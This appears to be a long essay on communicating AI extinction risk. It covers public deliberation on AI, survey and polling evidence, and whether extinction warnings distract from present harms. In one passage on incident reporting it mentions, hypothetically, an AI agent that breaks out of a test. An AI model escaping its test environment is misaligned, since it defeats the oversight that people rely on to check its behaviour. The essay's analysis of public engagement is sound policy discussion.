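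The advised switch from "existential risk" to "human extinction" makes the claim plainer but narrower. "Extinction, or losing control for good" avoids jargon and keeps the broader meaning. Hopeful facts also need dates because they can become outdated. For example, the page says the US AI Safety Institute is testing major models, but the US government renamed and refocused that institute in June 2025.

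### When caution misleads

A scientist who leaves out the worst outcomes because they sound dramatic can give people a false picture, even if she never exaggerates. Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, compared past projections of climate change with what happened. They found that scientists had underestimated the changes more often than they had overestimated them, and called this "erring on the side of least drama". They argue that this happens because scientists prize restraint, and so demand stronger proof for a surprising or frightening result than for a mild one.

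One of their cases is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 2007 projection that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. The range left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice sheets into the sea, because scientists could not yet model it well. The panel said so, but anyone who read only the numbers would have taken 59 centimetres for the worst case. A writer using the checklist would have stated the omission next to the figure, under the heading of conditions: "up to 59 centimetres, if the ice sheets do not start to flow faster, which we can't rule out".

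It is unclear whether AI researchers understate their fears in the same way. Coxon says executives do, and executives have commercial reasons to do so that climate scientists did not have. Someone could find out by asking researchers for anonymous estimates of the risk and comparing them with their public statements.

In the legislator's worked example, understating and overstating the danger can both raise her expected loss. If the true chance of large danger is 10 per cent and a cautious adviser tells her 5, she carries on instead of requiring tests, and her expected loss rises from 8.5 to 10. If the true chance is 20 per cent and an alarmed adviser tells her 40, she chooses a pause instead of tests, and her expected loss rises from 12 to 18. With her invented losses, the exaggeration does more harm. If the loss from carrying on in the dangerous world were 1,000 instead of 100, she would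 require tests even at 5 per cent, so the cautious adviser's understatement would do no harm. But if an adviser told her 0.4 per cent when the true chance was 10, she would carry on even with that larger loss, and her expected loss would be 100 instead of 8.5. An adviser can't know in advance whether understating or overstating is safer for every listener, so he should give her the number he believes.

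## Running a public deliberation on AI risk

An adviser can tell a legislator how likely he thinks a catastrophe is, but not how much delay to useful AI her constituents would accept to make it less likely. A poll would record their first reactions, which change with the wording of the question. In a deliberation, people get balanced information and hear opposing reasons before they give their views. Deliberation is better suited to deciding which trade-offs people should accept than to finding out how dangerous AI is, since forty citizens with a briefing booklet know less about the danger than the experts who disagree about it.

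### Deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies

In a deliberative poll, the organiser surveys a random sample of the public, gives them balanced material, has them discuss it in small groups and question experts with competing views, and then surveys them again. Participants don't have to agree, and the result is the change in their individual answers. The political scientist James Fishkin began developing the method in the late 1980s and ran the first such poll in Britain in 1994, according to Colorado Politics (2026). *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) reports more than 150 polls by his Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford University.

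A citizens' assembly also starts from a random sample, but its members write recommendations together. University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* defines assemblies this way and calls for the British government to set up a permanent assembly on AI. Assemblies tend to be smaller than deliberative polls and to last longer. A citizens' jury is smaller still. According to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025), a jury of 24 people met between September and December 2024 to consider AI in Irish health care and made 25 recommendations.

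The legislator needs a poll if she has three drafted bills and wants to know how informed voters would rate them. If she doesn't know what to draft, an assembly may propose something she hasn't thought of. She should also check who its members are, because organisers use the word "assembly" loosely. The Edinburgh proposal came out of a stakeholder assembly in March 2026, described in University of Edinburgh's *Informatics researchers contribute to report on shaping the future of AI*. The assembly's members had a professional interest in the subject and were not a random sample of the public.

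### The choices an organiser has to make

DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide* divides the work into what happens before, during and after the meetings. An organiser can spoil the result before the meetings begin.

The organiser has to begin by choosing a question that calls for a judgment citizens are entitled to make, such as "Should companies have to pass an outside test before they release more capable models, even if that delays useful products by several months?" To answer "Is AI dangerous?", they would have to make a forecast instead. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, points out that someone can believe in deliberation without knowing which questions about AI to give an assembly. The options should include doing nothing, or the organiser will have settled part of the matter herself.

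Next she has to recruit participants. For a 2025 citizens' assembly on AI in French-speaking Switzerland, the Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses, according to the EPFL AI Center, part of a university in Lausanne. Its *Citizen's Assembly on AI* reports that forty people took part. People who accept such an invitation probably have more free time and more interest in the subject than those who ignore it. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* warns that the time these events demand lets well-resourced groups dominate them. Paying participants and providing childcare help. It also helps to select a group of volunteers that matches the population, and on this subject that should include attitudes to AI as well as age and sex.

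Britain's *GM Nation?* debate of 2003 shows how the views of people who choose to take part in a public debate can differ from those of people recruited to reflect the general public. The government sponsored it before deciding whether farmers could grow genetically modified (GM) crops commercially. There were more than 600 meetings that anyone could attend, and about 37,000 people returned a questionnaire. More than half of them said they never wanted GM crops grown in Britain. The organisers also recruited 77 people to reflect the general public, who met in small groups, spent two weeks looking into the subject and met again. These people were much less certain at first than those who returned the questionnaire. As they learned more, they worried more about the risks, though they also saw more possible benefits in medicine and for poor countries.

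So the recruited group moved towards the volunteers' view without reaching it. A survey by Nick Pidgeon and colleagues in the same year found that about 36 per cent of the public opposed GM food, while roughly as many neither supported nor opposed it. The questions differed, so the figures are not directly comparable, but a minister who counted only the questionnaires would have missed a large undecided group. Open meetings can still help collect arguments. *Can California's new online platform help rebuild democracy?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes how California has combined the two approaches. In May 2026 anybody in the state could answer a survey on AI's economic effects, and the state planned to hold video discussions among a random sample in June.

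The briefing should contain the best case for and against each option. The Program for Public Consultation, a research group at the University of Maryland, has experts from each side check that its briefings are accurate and that the arguments are the strongest available. Its respondents read the briefing at home and answer questions without discussing it. An organiser could add a group that only reads the briefing to a deliberative poll, to learn how much discussion adds to the effect of reading. A briefing on AI risk should give each policy the same space, but show the full range of expert estimates of the danger.

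When inviting speakers, the organizer should look for disagreement about policy as well as about danger. A panel with one worried expert and one calm one might never reach a policy dispute like the one between Dario Amodei and Eli Lifland over a pause. Participants should choose the questions for the experts. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) describes Stanford's online platform, where each group drafts, edits and ranks its questions.

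The platform randomly assigns participants to rooms of 5 to 12 people. Software manages the speaking queue and gives each speaker up to 45 seconds, and the group can vote to move on. A recorded voice introduced the topics, and an observer writing for Democracy Technologies missed the human touch. A human moderator can notice that someone is upset, which matters more when the subject is extinction than voting rules. But human moderators cost more, and they can steer a group without meaning to.

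Goyal and colleagues also studied what changes people's minds. They had a language model rate 6,232 statements from 116 groups that discussed political reform, climate and the economy. When members of a group expressed more support for a proposal, opinion in the group shifted further towards it, even among people who had said nothing about it. The link was stronger where speakers gave reasons and examples, but new information made no comparable difference. These correlations may reflect differences between groups that the researchers could not measure, but they suggest that a moderator should ask people for their reasons more often than for new information.

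Letting each participant talk to a chatbot would be cheaper. Hewitt and colleagues tried this with 4,088 Americans and 65 proposals from earlier deliberative polls. The conversations tended to move opinions in the same direction as the polls had. However, the polls had narrowed the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and the chatbots did not narrow it. Perhaps people need to meet their opponents for the gap to narrow.

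Finally, whoever has the power to act should say in advance what they will do with the result, and by when. The European Commission received 23 recommendations from about 150 randomly selected citizens on protecting democracy, with AI among the topics. According to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*, the Commission said they would "inform its work", a promise that commits it to very little. A firmer promise would be to accept or reject each recommendation within 90 days and give reasons.

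### What a control group adds

People's answers change when a pollster asks them again. Goyal and colleagues compared participants in two large deliberative polls with control groups who answered both surveys without deliberating. The controls' opinions consistently moved closer together. Without control groups, researchers might have mistaken this movement for consensus produced by discussion.

Discussion did change who agreed with whom. Suppose Anna favours a pause more strongly than Ben. If both drift towards the middle, Anna is still the stronger supporter, but if each hears an argument that persuades them, Ben may end up favouring it more than she does. Reversals like this were more common among participants than among controls on 97 per cent of the questions in one poll and 93 per cent in the other.

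The sizes of the participant and control groups determine how small an effect the organiser can detect. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a poll from October 2025 with 202 participants across the United States and 52 in Colorado, and control groups of 273 and 67. In an invented example with groups of the same sizes, people rate their support for a proposal from 0 to 100. In both places, average support rises by 12 points among participants and 4 among controls, a net effect of 8 points.

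If individual changes have a standard deviation of 40 points, the standard error of the net effect is:

- nationally: 40 × √(1/202 + 1/273) = 3.7 points
- in Colorado: 40 × √(1/52 + 1/67) = 7.4 points

The estimated effect is 8 points both nationally and in Colorado. The 95 per cent interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, runs from about 1 to 15 points nationally and from about −6 to 22 in Colorado. The Colorado sample is too small to distinguish an effect of 8 points from no effect, so a journalist would be wrong to write that deliberation changed minds in the country but not in Colorado. To have a four in five chance of detecting a true effect of 8 points, the organiser would need about 390 people in each group.

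Even the national interval is slightly too narrow, because people who share a room influence each other. If the changes of people in a room of ten are correlated at only 0.05, the variance of the participants' average is 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45 times as large, and the interval runs from just below 0 to 16.

A lecture can also change minds, but the change is harder to interpret. At a Harvard event in March 2026, Nate Soares spoke for 13 minutes, then talked for about 35 minutes with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, before taking questions. Kestin and Soares matched the before-and-after survey answers of 89 people, about half the audience. The median estimate of existential risk rose from 50 to 70 per cent, but people answered by choosing a range, so the median could only move in big steps. The mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and 61 per cent of people chose the same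 range both times.

The share of participants who were very or completely confident in their estimate also rose, from 17 per cent before the event to 28 per cent afterwards. The gain was largest among the 15 people who had known little about the subject, of whom 60 per cent raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it.

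The newcomers may have learned something true, or they may have heard one side's best advocate and mistaken a good case for the whole debate. We can't tell which from the survey, because it had no control group, the audience chose to come, and the speaker was a co-author. Kestin and Soares also acknowledge that people may have felt pressure to give a higher answer. One could test this by inviting an equally good speaker who thinks the danger is small. If newcomers left that talk just as confident in a lower number, their confidence would be better evidence of the speaker's persuasiveness than of the actual risk from AI.

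### What people have deliberated about so far

Organisers have already held several deliberations on AI. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI* describes the largest in the table below, Meta's forum on chatbots, which ran in four countries with a control group in each. The lab's *People Shaping AI* covers a forum on AI agents with six companies, including Microsoft, Meta and Cohere.

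| Deliberation | Participants | Main subjects | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta forum, 2023 | 1,545 in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the US | What sources chatbots use, how human they seem, whether users may have romances with them | Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab |
| Irish citizens' jury, 2024 | 24 | AI in health care | The Irish Times |
| Swiss citizens' assembly, 2025 | 40 | Privacy, transparency, human control | EPFL AI Center |
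| US deliberative poll, October 2025 | 202 nationally, 52 in Colorado | Colorado's law on automated decisions in work, health care and housing | Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab |
| Industry-wide forum, November 2025 | 503 in the US and India | How AI agents should act for users | Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab |
| Engaged California, 2026 | Open survey, then a random sample | Jobs and the economy | Los Angeles Times |

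None of the organisers' accounts lists human extinction or loss of control among the subjects. The Swiss proposals on human control come closest, though EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master* mentions only worries about cyberattacks, deepfakes and privacy. Meta also held an earlier, larger forum in 32 countries, but it was about bullying and harassment in virtual worlds.

In several of these events, people became more comfortable with AI. After Meta's chatbot forum, participants viewed AI's effects more positively, especially if they had known little about it. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that the views of users and non-users also moved closer together. Participants in the industry-wide forum were cautious about agents handling medical or financial tasks, but more open to it if the agent had to ask for approval before completing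 an action. An abstract on the website of Stanford's Center on Democracy, Development and the Rule of Law (CDDRL) describes a controlled poll on using AI in refugee placement, welfare and parole, in which support rose as people learned about the cases.

Deliberation may not reassure people about extinction in the same way, because its effect depends on what there is to learn. An appeals process gives people reason to worry less about a parole system, but learning that no company has a plan for aligning much more capable systems gives them reason to worry more. The recruited members of *GM Nation?* also grew more concerned as they learned.

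Several people now want to put the larger questions to the public. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly, independent of laboratories and national governments, to decide how fast frontier AI should advance. The Citizens' Track on AI campaigns for citizen deliberation in international AI governance. In June 2026 an Irish parliamentary committee recommended a national assembly on AI and other technology, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

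A first attempt need not be expensive. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) describes online dialogues on rules for AI assistants that involved more than 1,500 Americans and cost about $10,000. Participants mostly responded to one another's written statements. This costs less than a weekend of conversation, but participants probably explore the issues less deeply.

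### Cambridge and recombinant DNA

Citizens have deliberated about a possible catastrophe from new technology before. In 1976 Harvard University planned a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for research on recombinant DNA, in which scientists transfer genes from one organism to another. Some biologists feared that a dangerous new germ might escape, while others, including some at Harvard, thought this very unlikely. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held public hearings, and in July the city council asked for a three-month halt to the riskier experiments. It later extended the halt.

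The city manager appointed eight residents to review the matter. They included a former mayor who ran a heating-oil business, an engineer and a physician, but nobody who worked on recombinant DNA. They studied it for about four months and heard scientists from both sides, who cross-examined each other at one session. In January 1977 they unanimously recommended letting the research go ahead under the federal safety rules, with some stricter local ones and a city committee to oversee it. The council enacted these recommendations in February.

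The halt gave the board time to do a specific job, and the council acted within weeks of getting the board's answer. The epidemic never came, but that doesn't prove the board was right. The board couldn't show what the public thought, because an official had picked its members, but it did show that people without scientific training could understand a technical dispute well enough to write workable rules.

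A board on frontier AI would have a harder job. Biologists could test whether weakened bacteria survived outside the laboratory, but nobody can yet run such a test on a system more capable than people. Cambridge could also protect its residents from an accident at Harvard by stopping the work there, but stopping a company from training AI models in the city would leave them just as exposed to models from elsewhere.

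### Does deliberation reduce avoidance?

Some people avoid thinking about AI risk because it frightens them. A deliberation might bring them back to the subject by paying them for time to think about it and letting them do so with others instead of alone. They would also see for themselves that other people care and, if an official has promised to answer them, might feel that their views can make a difference.

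Each of these could fail. Calm people might persuade a worried person that there is nothing to fear, as in the smoke experiment. Participants may feel less able to change anything than they did before if a ministry ignores their recommendations. And telling people how many others cared had little effect in the climate experiment in 63 countries.

No study appears to have directly tested whether deliberating about AI risk makes people less likely to avoid the subject. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, argues that involving the public would "ease anxiety" and increase the use of AI, but does not test this. Lower anxiety also wouldn't show that people avoid the subject less, since a person can feel calmer because she has stopped thinking about it, or worry more after learning to face it.

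The closest evidence is about politics in general. Fishkin and colleagues brought 523 American voters together in 2019 to discuss five national issues. About a year later, a follow-up survey found that the participants were more engaged in politics than a control group. In *The Jury and Democracy* (2010), John Gastil and colleagues matched court records with voting records and found that people who had seldom voted were somewhat more likely to vote after deliberating on a criminal jury. This evidence is useful because courts summon jurors whether or not they are interested. But thinking about extinction is more frightening than voting or following an election campaign, so an experience that encourages people to take part in politics may do little to encourage them to think about extinction.

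The evidence on conversation itself is weaker. Matthew Goldberg and colleagues (2019) surveyed the same Americans twice and found that talking about global warming with friends and family predicted knowing more about the scientific consensus later, and that knowing more predicted talking more later. This suggests that conversation and knowledge reinforce each other. Nobody assigned people to talk, though, so some other difference between them could explain part of the pattern.

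The harder problem is that people who avoid a subject will probably decline an invitation to spend a weekend on it. A deliberation could then seem better at reducing avoidance than it is, because the people who most needed it didn't come. Michael Neblo and colleagues (2010) offer some hope, since they found that people put off by ordinary party politics were often willing to deliberate. But that may not be true of people who avoid AI risk because they don't want to hear that everyone might die.

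A researcher could get around this by paying people to discuss "an issue in the news" and randomly assigning half of them to AI risk and half to a duller subject, such as parking. She would have to tell them the subject before they began and let them leave. Three months later, she would ask everyone, including those who left, how much they would charge to read a text about AI risk and how much to read one about concrete. If the extra amount charged for the AI text was smaller in the AI group than in the parking group, deliberation would have reduced avoidance. Excluding the people who left would bias the comparison, because the AI group would seem less avoidant after losing the people who most wanted to avoid the subject.

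### Who controls the result, and who acts on it

An organiser with a strong opinion can bias a deliberation through the briefing. Expert vetting reduces this danger but can't remove it, because the organiser also picks the experts. She could measure the briefing's influence by having two opposed groups each write one and randomly assigning each version to half of the rooms. If both halves ended up with similar views, the framing would have mattered little. If their views differed widely, she should report both results instead of an average.

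Sponsors have more power over the agenda than over participants' answers. The companies in the industry-wide forum let outside academics and non-profits vet the briefing for balance and accuracy. But the forum covered how AI agents should behave, not whether companies should build more capable ones, and a balanced briefing couldn't make up for that omission. An independent board could choose the agenda, or participants could vote to add to it. Public funding alone wouldn't solve the problem, because governments have interests in AI too.

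Whoever owns the software also has some influence. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, warns that private companies control much of the infrastructure and that automated summaries tend to lose uncommon views. In his hypothetical example, 200 of 10,000 comments on a transit plan concern one immigrant neighbourhood, and the summary folds them into a general category. A summary could likewise fold a warning about extinction into "safety concerns". He wants participants to be able to see how the software has classified their contributions and report mistakes, and he wants platforms to be open-source and under public control.

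Critics are right that a vote in a small assembly is an imprecise measure of public opinion. Even if the assembly is a perfectly random sample of 40 people, 60 per cent support for a policy has a margin of error of about 15 points either way. An assembly is better at producing proposals and reasons, which others can judge on their merits. A poll can then measure how many people agree. The Swiss organisers surveyed 734 residents before their assembly met. A second survey on the assembly's 20 proposals would show how many of them appealed to people who had not taken part.

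Officials may ignore the advice, which is the most discouraging outcome. Colorado's deliberators considered a law that others were already rewriting. According to Government Technology, a separate policy group agreed unanimously on a new framework, and the state's chief information officer had said that any changes were "in the legislators' hands". In France, President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member citizens' convention on climate "without filter", apart from three that he rejected. The government then weakened or dropped many of them, and in 2021 the members rated its response 3.3 out of 10 on average.

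Governments can legally ignore an assembly's recommendations almost everywhere, and they should be able to, because voters can remove a legislator but not a randomly selected citizen. An assembly can still have influence if people know how its recommendations will be handled. In 2017 an Irish assembly of 99 citizens recommended much wider access to abortion. A parliamentary committee examined the proposals, the government called a referendum, and in May 2018 about 66 per cent of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban.

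## Keeping the debate from hardening into opposed camps

Ireland's assembly took up a subject that had divided people for decades. Many people have not yet chosen a side on AI, so there is still time to keep the debate from settling into camps that no longer listen to each other. The divide could be between people who worry about present harms and people who fear catastrophe, between political parties, or between groups that each think the other is only protecting its money.

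### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Many people who study biased or badly used AI object to warnings about extinction. The best-known statement of their case is an editorial of June 2023, Nature's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. It makes three claims, each of which needs different evidence:

- Doomsday talk draws attention away from harms that AI already causes.
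- It helps technology companies, because countries that think AI is all-powerful compete to build it, which encourages investment and weakens the case for regulation.
- It lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation.

Huw Price answered the editorial by arguing that a bad enough outcome deserves attention even if it is unlikely. That is a reason to discuss extinction, but it doesn't show whether the discussion distracts anyone.

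Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim about distraction in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first and third were in the United States, and the second was split equally between the United States and Britain. One group read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the groups' headlines would differ only in topic.

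Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings. "Clear" marks results that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

| What people rated | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
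| AI's capability to cause existential harm (scale 1–5) | +0.28, clear | not asked | +0.25, clear |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1–5) | +0.18, clear | not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1–10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1–10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

All the clear results are increases. The only sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which narrowly missed significance and did not recur in the third. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, so even if headlines had no effect, three or four results would probably look significant by chance before any correction. Judging by the reported P-value, the third experiment is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. If extinction headlines do make readers take present harms less seriously, the immediate effect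 is probably small.

The ratings warrant some caution because people in the third experiment rated the impact of existential risks about as high as that of present ones, which is strange if one of the outcomes is the end of humanity. Some of them may have been scoring how seriously they took the scenario rather than its impact.

### What the experiments leave open

A reader can rate every harm as serious, but a parliamentary committee has a limited number of hearing days. Hoes and Gilardi did not test lawmakers, funders or newspapers. A review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), likewise says the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

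*Attention on existential risk from AI likely hasn't*, a forum post from late 2023, gathered some evidence on whether talk of extinction had drawn institutions away from AI's current harms. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October after months of such talk, also covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League and had warned that money and legislative attention might shift, called it "quite comprehensive". In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave her organisation $1.33 million over three years, up from $0.57 million over five years in 2021. But three of the four discussions of risk at the British government's AI Safety Summit that November dealt with subjects related to existential risk.

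This evidence covers only a few months, and nobody knows what the order or the grants would have looked like without the warnings. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, though it did not rule out catastrophe.

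Measuring whether warnings of catastrophe distract an institution from AI's present harms requires counting the amount of time spent on those harms as well as their share of the total. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a committee spends 10 days a year on AI, all on present harms. After a wave of warnings it spends 20 days on AI, 8 of them on catastrophe. The share for present harms has fallen from 100 to 60 per cent, yet they now get 12 days instead of 10. The 10 extra days came from some other subject, whose supporters may have more reason to complain than people concerned about present harms.

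The post concludes that the argument about distraction isn't worth having. If two people agreed on how likely and how bad each harm was, they would mostly agree on how much attention it deserved. A moderator can therefore give present harms and catastrophe separate places on the agenda, then ask which measures would help with both. Brauner and Chan argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that work on AI's current problems could also help prevent extinction. For example, a duty to report incidents would cover a voice-cloning fraud as well as an agent that breaks out of a test. Where a measure helps with only one, the group should compare the actual money or staff hours involved.

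### What the parties disagree about

In the United States, Democrats are more worried than Republicans about the speed of AI. Hendrix collected the party figures for January, September and October 2026. The other figures come from YouGov's *Trump's approval falls to Biden levels, AI concern remains high* and its reports on two later polls.

| Poll in 2026 | What people said | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
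|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January | Moving too quickly | 64% | 54% | 10 |
| Economist/YouGov, early May | Moving too fast | 77% | 68% | 9 |
| Economist/YouGov, 29 May–1 June | Advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% | 5 |
| Economist/YouGov, July | Advancing too quickly | 68% | 56% | 12 |
| CBS News/YouGov, September | Companies should stop or slow down | 68% | 41% | 27 |
| AP-NORC, September | Developing too fast | 76% | 54% | 22 |
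| Economist/YouGov, October | Advancing too quickly | 82% | 59% | 23 |

The questions and respondents differed between polls, so the last column is not good evidence that the parties diverged in the autumn. AP-NORC grouped independents who lean towards a party with that party's supporters. The three answers in the early May poll add up to 100 per cent, so nobody counted as unsure, which raises both parties' figures.

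The two most comparable polls are YouGov's from July and October, which show the gap between the parties growing from 12 to 23 points. The first sampled adult citizens and the second sampled registered voters. If each party made up about a third of each sample, the margin of error on that 11-point change is also about 11 points. Worry rose in both parties between the two polls, slightly among Republicans and a lot among Democrats.

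Pew Research Center has repeated some questions word for word, so its results are better evidence of change. IP CloseUp's *GOP and Dem Voters are Equally Concerned About A.I* (2026) quotes one series in which the share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 31 per cent in 2021 to 51 per cent in 2025. Republicans had been the more worried party, but their share fell by 9 points after 2023, to 50 per cent.

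While the parties converged in their concern about AI, Republicans came to trust those in charge of it more and Democrats came to trust them less. In Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), the share of Republicans with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively fell from 70 to 61 per cent between 2024 and February 2026, while the share of Democrats rose from 54 to 74 per cent. This is probably because Donald Trump had replaced Joe Biden as president. The gap between the parties on companies' ability to use AI responsibly also grew, from 1 point in 2024 to 12 in 2026.

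Republicans and Democrats differ more over whom to trust than over whether to worry about AI. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 53 per cent of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) also found that AI was not a polarised issue, though the parties differed in how much they trusted scientists to look after the public's interests.

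### How campaigns can make an issue partisan

In April 2026, 51 per cent of voters thought Democrats would handle AI better and 46 per cent thought Republicans would, a difference within the margin of error (Fox News, 2026). By late October, Democrats were using anxiety about AI to rally support for the next presidential election, according to Mills and Curi's *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (2026). No Democratic campaign advertisement mentioned data centres between 2020 and 2024, but 659 did in the 2026 campaign, according to Ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), which draws on reporting by Politico.

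Voters were less divided than the campaigns. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports an August survey in which 76 per cent of Democrats and 52 per cent of Republicans opposed a data centre in their community. Voters also approved 40 of 41 local or state measures to restrict data centres. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) cautions that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio and that they ranged from bans to planning rules. When people in the August survey explained their opposition in their own words, only 13 per cent expressed a broad distrust of AI and its makers.

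Politicians can still divide voters who start out fairly close together. James Druckman, Erik Peterson and Rune Slothuus (2013) tested how party labels change the effect of an argument. As *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) describes the design, people read strong or weak arguments for and against a policy. Some saw no party labels, some saw which side each party took, and some also learned that the parties were far apart. People tended to side with the stronger argument unless the parties seemed far apart. In that case, they followed their own party even if its argument was weak, and were more confident in the opinion they reached.

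Presidents can have a similar effect on legislators. Frances Lee, in *Beyond Ideology* (2009), found that the parties in the American Senate divided more sharply on a subject once the president had put it on his agenda, even on subjects such as science and space, which have little to do with left and right. Trump has now taken a public position on AI, telling reporters in September that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to Hendrix.

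Climate change shows how far a debate can split along party lines. *A Widening Gap* (Riley Dunlap and Aaron McCright, 2008) tracked Gallup polls on whether the effects of global warming had begun. In the late 1990s, about half of each party's supporters said they had. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats said so, but only about four in ten Republicans. *Party Cues in the News* (Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula, 2021) found that Republicans' doubts tended to grow after Democratic politicians featured more heavily in climate coverage. If AI follows the same course, Democrats who campaign on AI risk could make Republicans less worried about it.

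Climate change is a poor comparison in several ways. Most climate scientists agreed on the main facts as the public divided, whereas AI researchers disagree about the risk of extinction. Fossil fuel companies mostly wanted weaker rules, but AI companies have paid for campaigns on both sides. Republicans who oppose a data centre near their homes also have a personal reason for suspicion, which few people had about carbon dioxide.

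### Whether to make AI risk prominent

Some campaigners want AI risk to be as prominent as possible. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that effective governance requires public engagement. On this view, politicians hear from companies every day and will act against them only if voters demand it. Others fear that publicity will make the issue partisan, and would rather have legislators from both parties agree quietly. Simon Bazelon and Matthew Yglesias (2021) called this alternative "Secret Congress" and argued that American legislators pass many laws together on subjects that get little publicity, because neither party gains by blocking them.

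The campaigners need to settle their disagreement about two quantities, how much publicity raises a bill's chance of reaching a vote and how much it lowers the bill's chance of passing if it does. To use invented numbers, suppose a quiet bill has a 20 per cent chance of reaching a vote and a 70 per cent chance of passing if it does, or 14 per cent overall. If publicity raises the first chance to 60 per cent but lowers the second to 30, the overall chance is 18 per cent and publicity is slightly better. If publicity lowers the second chance to 20 per cent instead, the overall chance is 12 per cent and the quiet approach is better.

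The best-known vote so far gives some support to both strategies. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. AI was not yet a campaign theme, so advocates of the quiet strategy can cite the near-unanimous result. But the vote only blocked a proposal, and Broadband Breakfast's *Midterms Could Change the Politics of AI* (2026) shows how hard it is to pass one. Blair Levin, a former telecommunications official, expected Democrats to reject a bill that broadly overrode state AI laws and Trump to reject one that left them in place.

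Evan Swarztrauber, a consultant on the same panel, predicted that if Democrats won the Senate in a wave, Republicans could move towards tougher AI bills. The Democrats did win the Senate, but a bill still needs either the president's signature or two-thirds of both chambers, so it will probably need many Republican votes. If more Republicans in the new Congress support measures such as the AI LEAD Act, which the Democrat Dick Durbin and the Republican Josh Hawley introduced together, the case for prominence will be stronger. If Republican support falls, those who preferred to work quietly will have been right to worry.

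A moderator can combine the strategies by describing what a bill would do before saying who wrote it. She can also measure how much the party label matters by telling only a random half of the audience which party proposed the bill. Suppose 70 per cent of Democrats and 60 per cent of Republicans support it without the label, and 80 per cent of Democrats and 40 per cent of Republicans support it with the label. The label has then widened the gap between the parties from 10 points to 40.

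### Who gains from what they say

Almost everyone who speaks about AI risk has something to gain. An executive who calls his product dangerous also implies that it is powerful, and a large company may cope with strict rules more easily than a small one. Ynet reports that Anthropic gave about $40 million to organisations linked to Public First, which backs candidates who want stricter rules. According to *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026), the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz contributed $116 million, mainly to Republicans. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave $50 million, mainly to Republican campaigns.

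Researchers have interests too. Donors who fear catastrophe fund much of the research on it, so a scientist who concluded that the danger was small might lose her next grant. The same is true of people who study present harms, because the Ford and MacArthur foundations are major funders of their organisations.

This spending makes Nature's claim about the companies look too broad. If warnings of extinction served the whole industry, its leading investors would have little reason to fund a group that opposes candidates who want stricter rules. Different companies gain from different rules. More evidence supports the claim that belief in AI's power fuels a race between countries, and Trump's remark is one example. But people can believe AI is powerful without thinking it is dangerous, and Trump rejects the warnings.

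A listener can weigh a speaker's interest by asking how much more likely the speaker would be to make a claim if it were true than if it were false. In the invented example below, the listener starts out thinking there is a 10 per cent chance that a company's new model is dangerous.

| Who gives the warning | Chance of a warning if the model is dangerous | Chance of a warning if it is safe | Listener's estimate after the warning |
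|---|---|---|---|
| An executive who gains from looking powerful | 60% | 40% | 14% |
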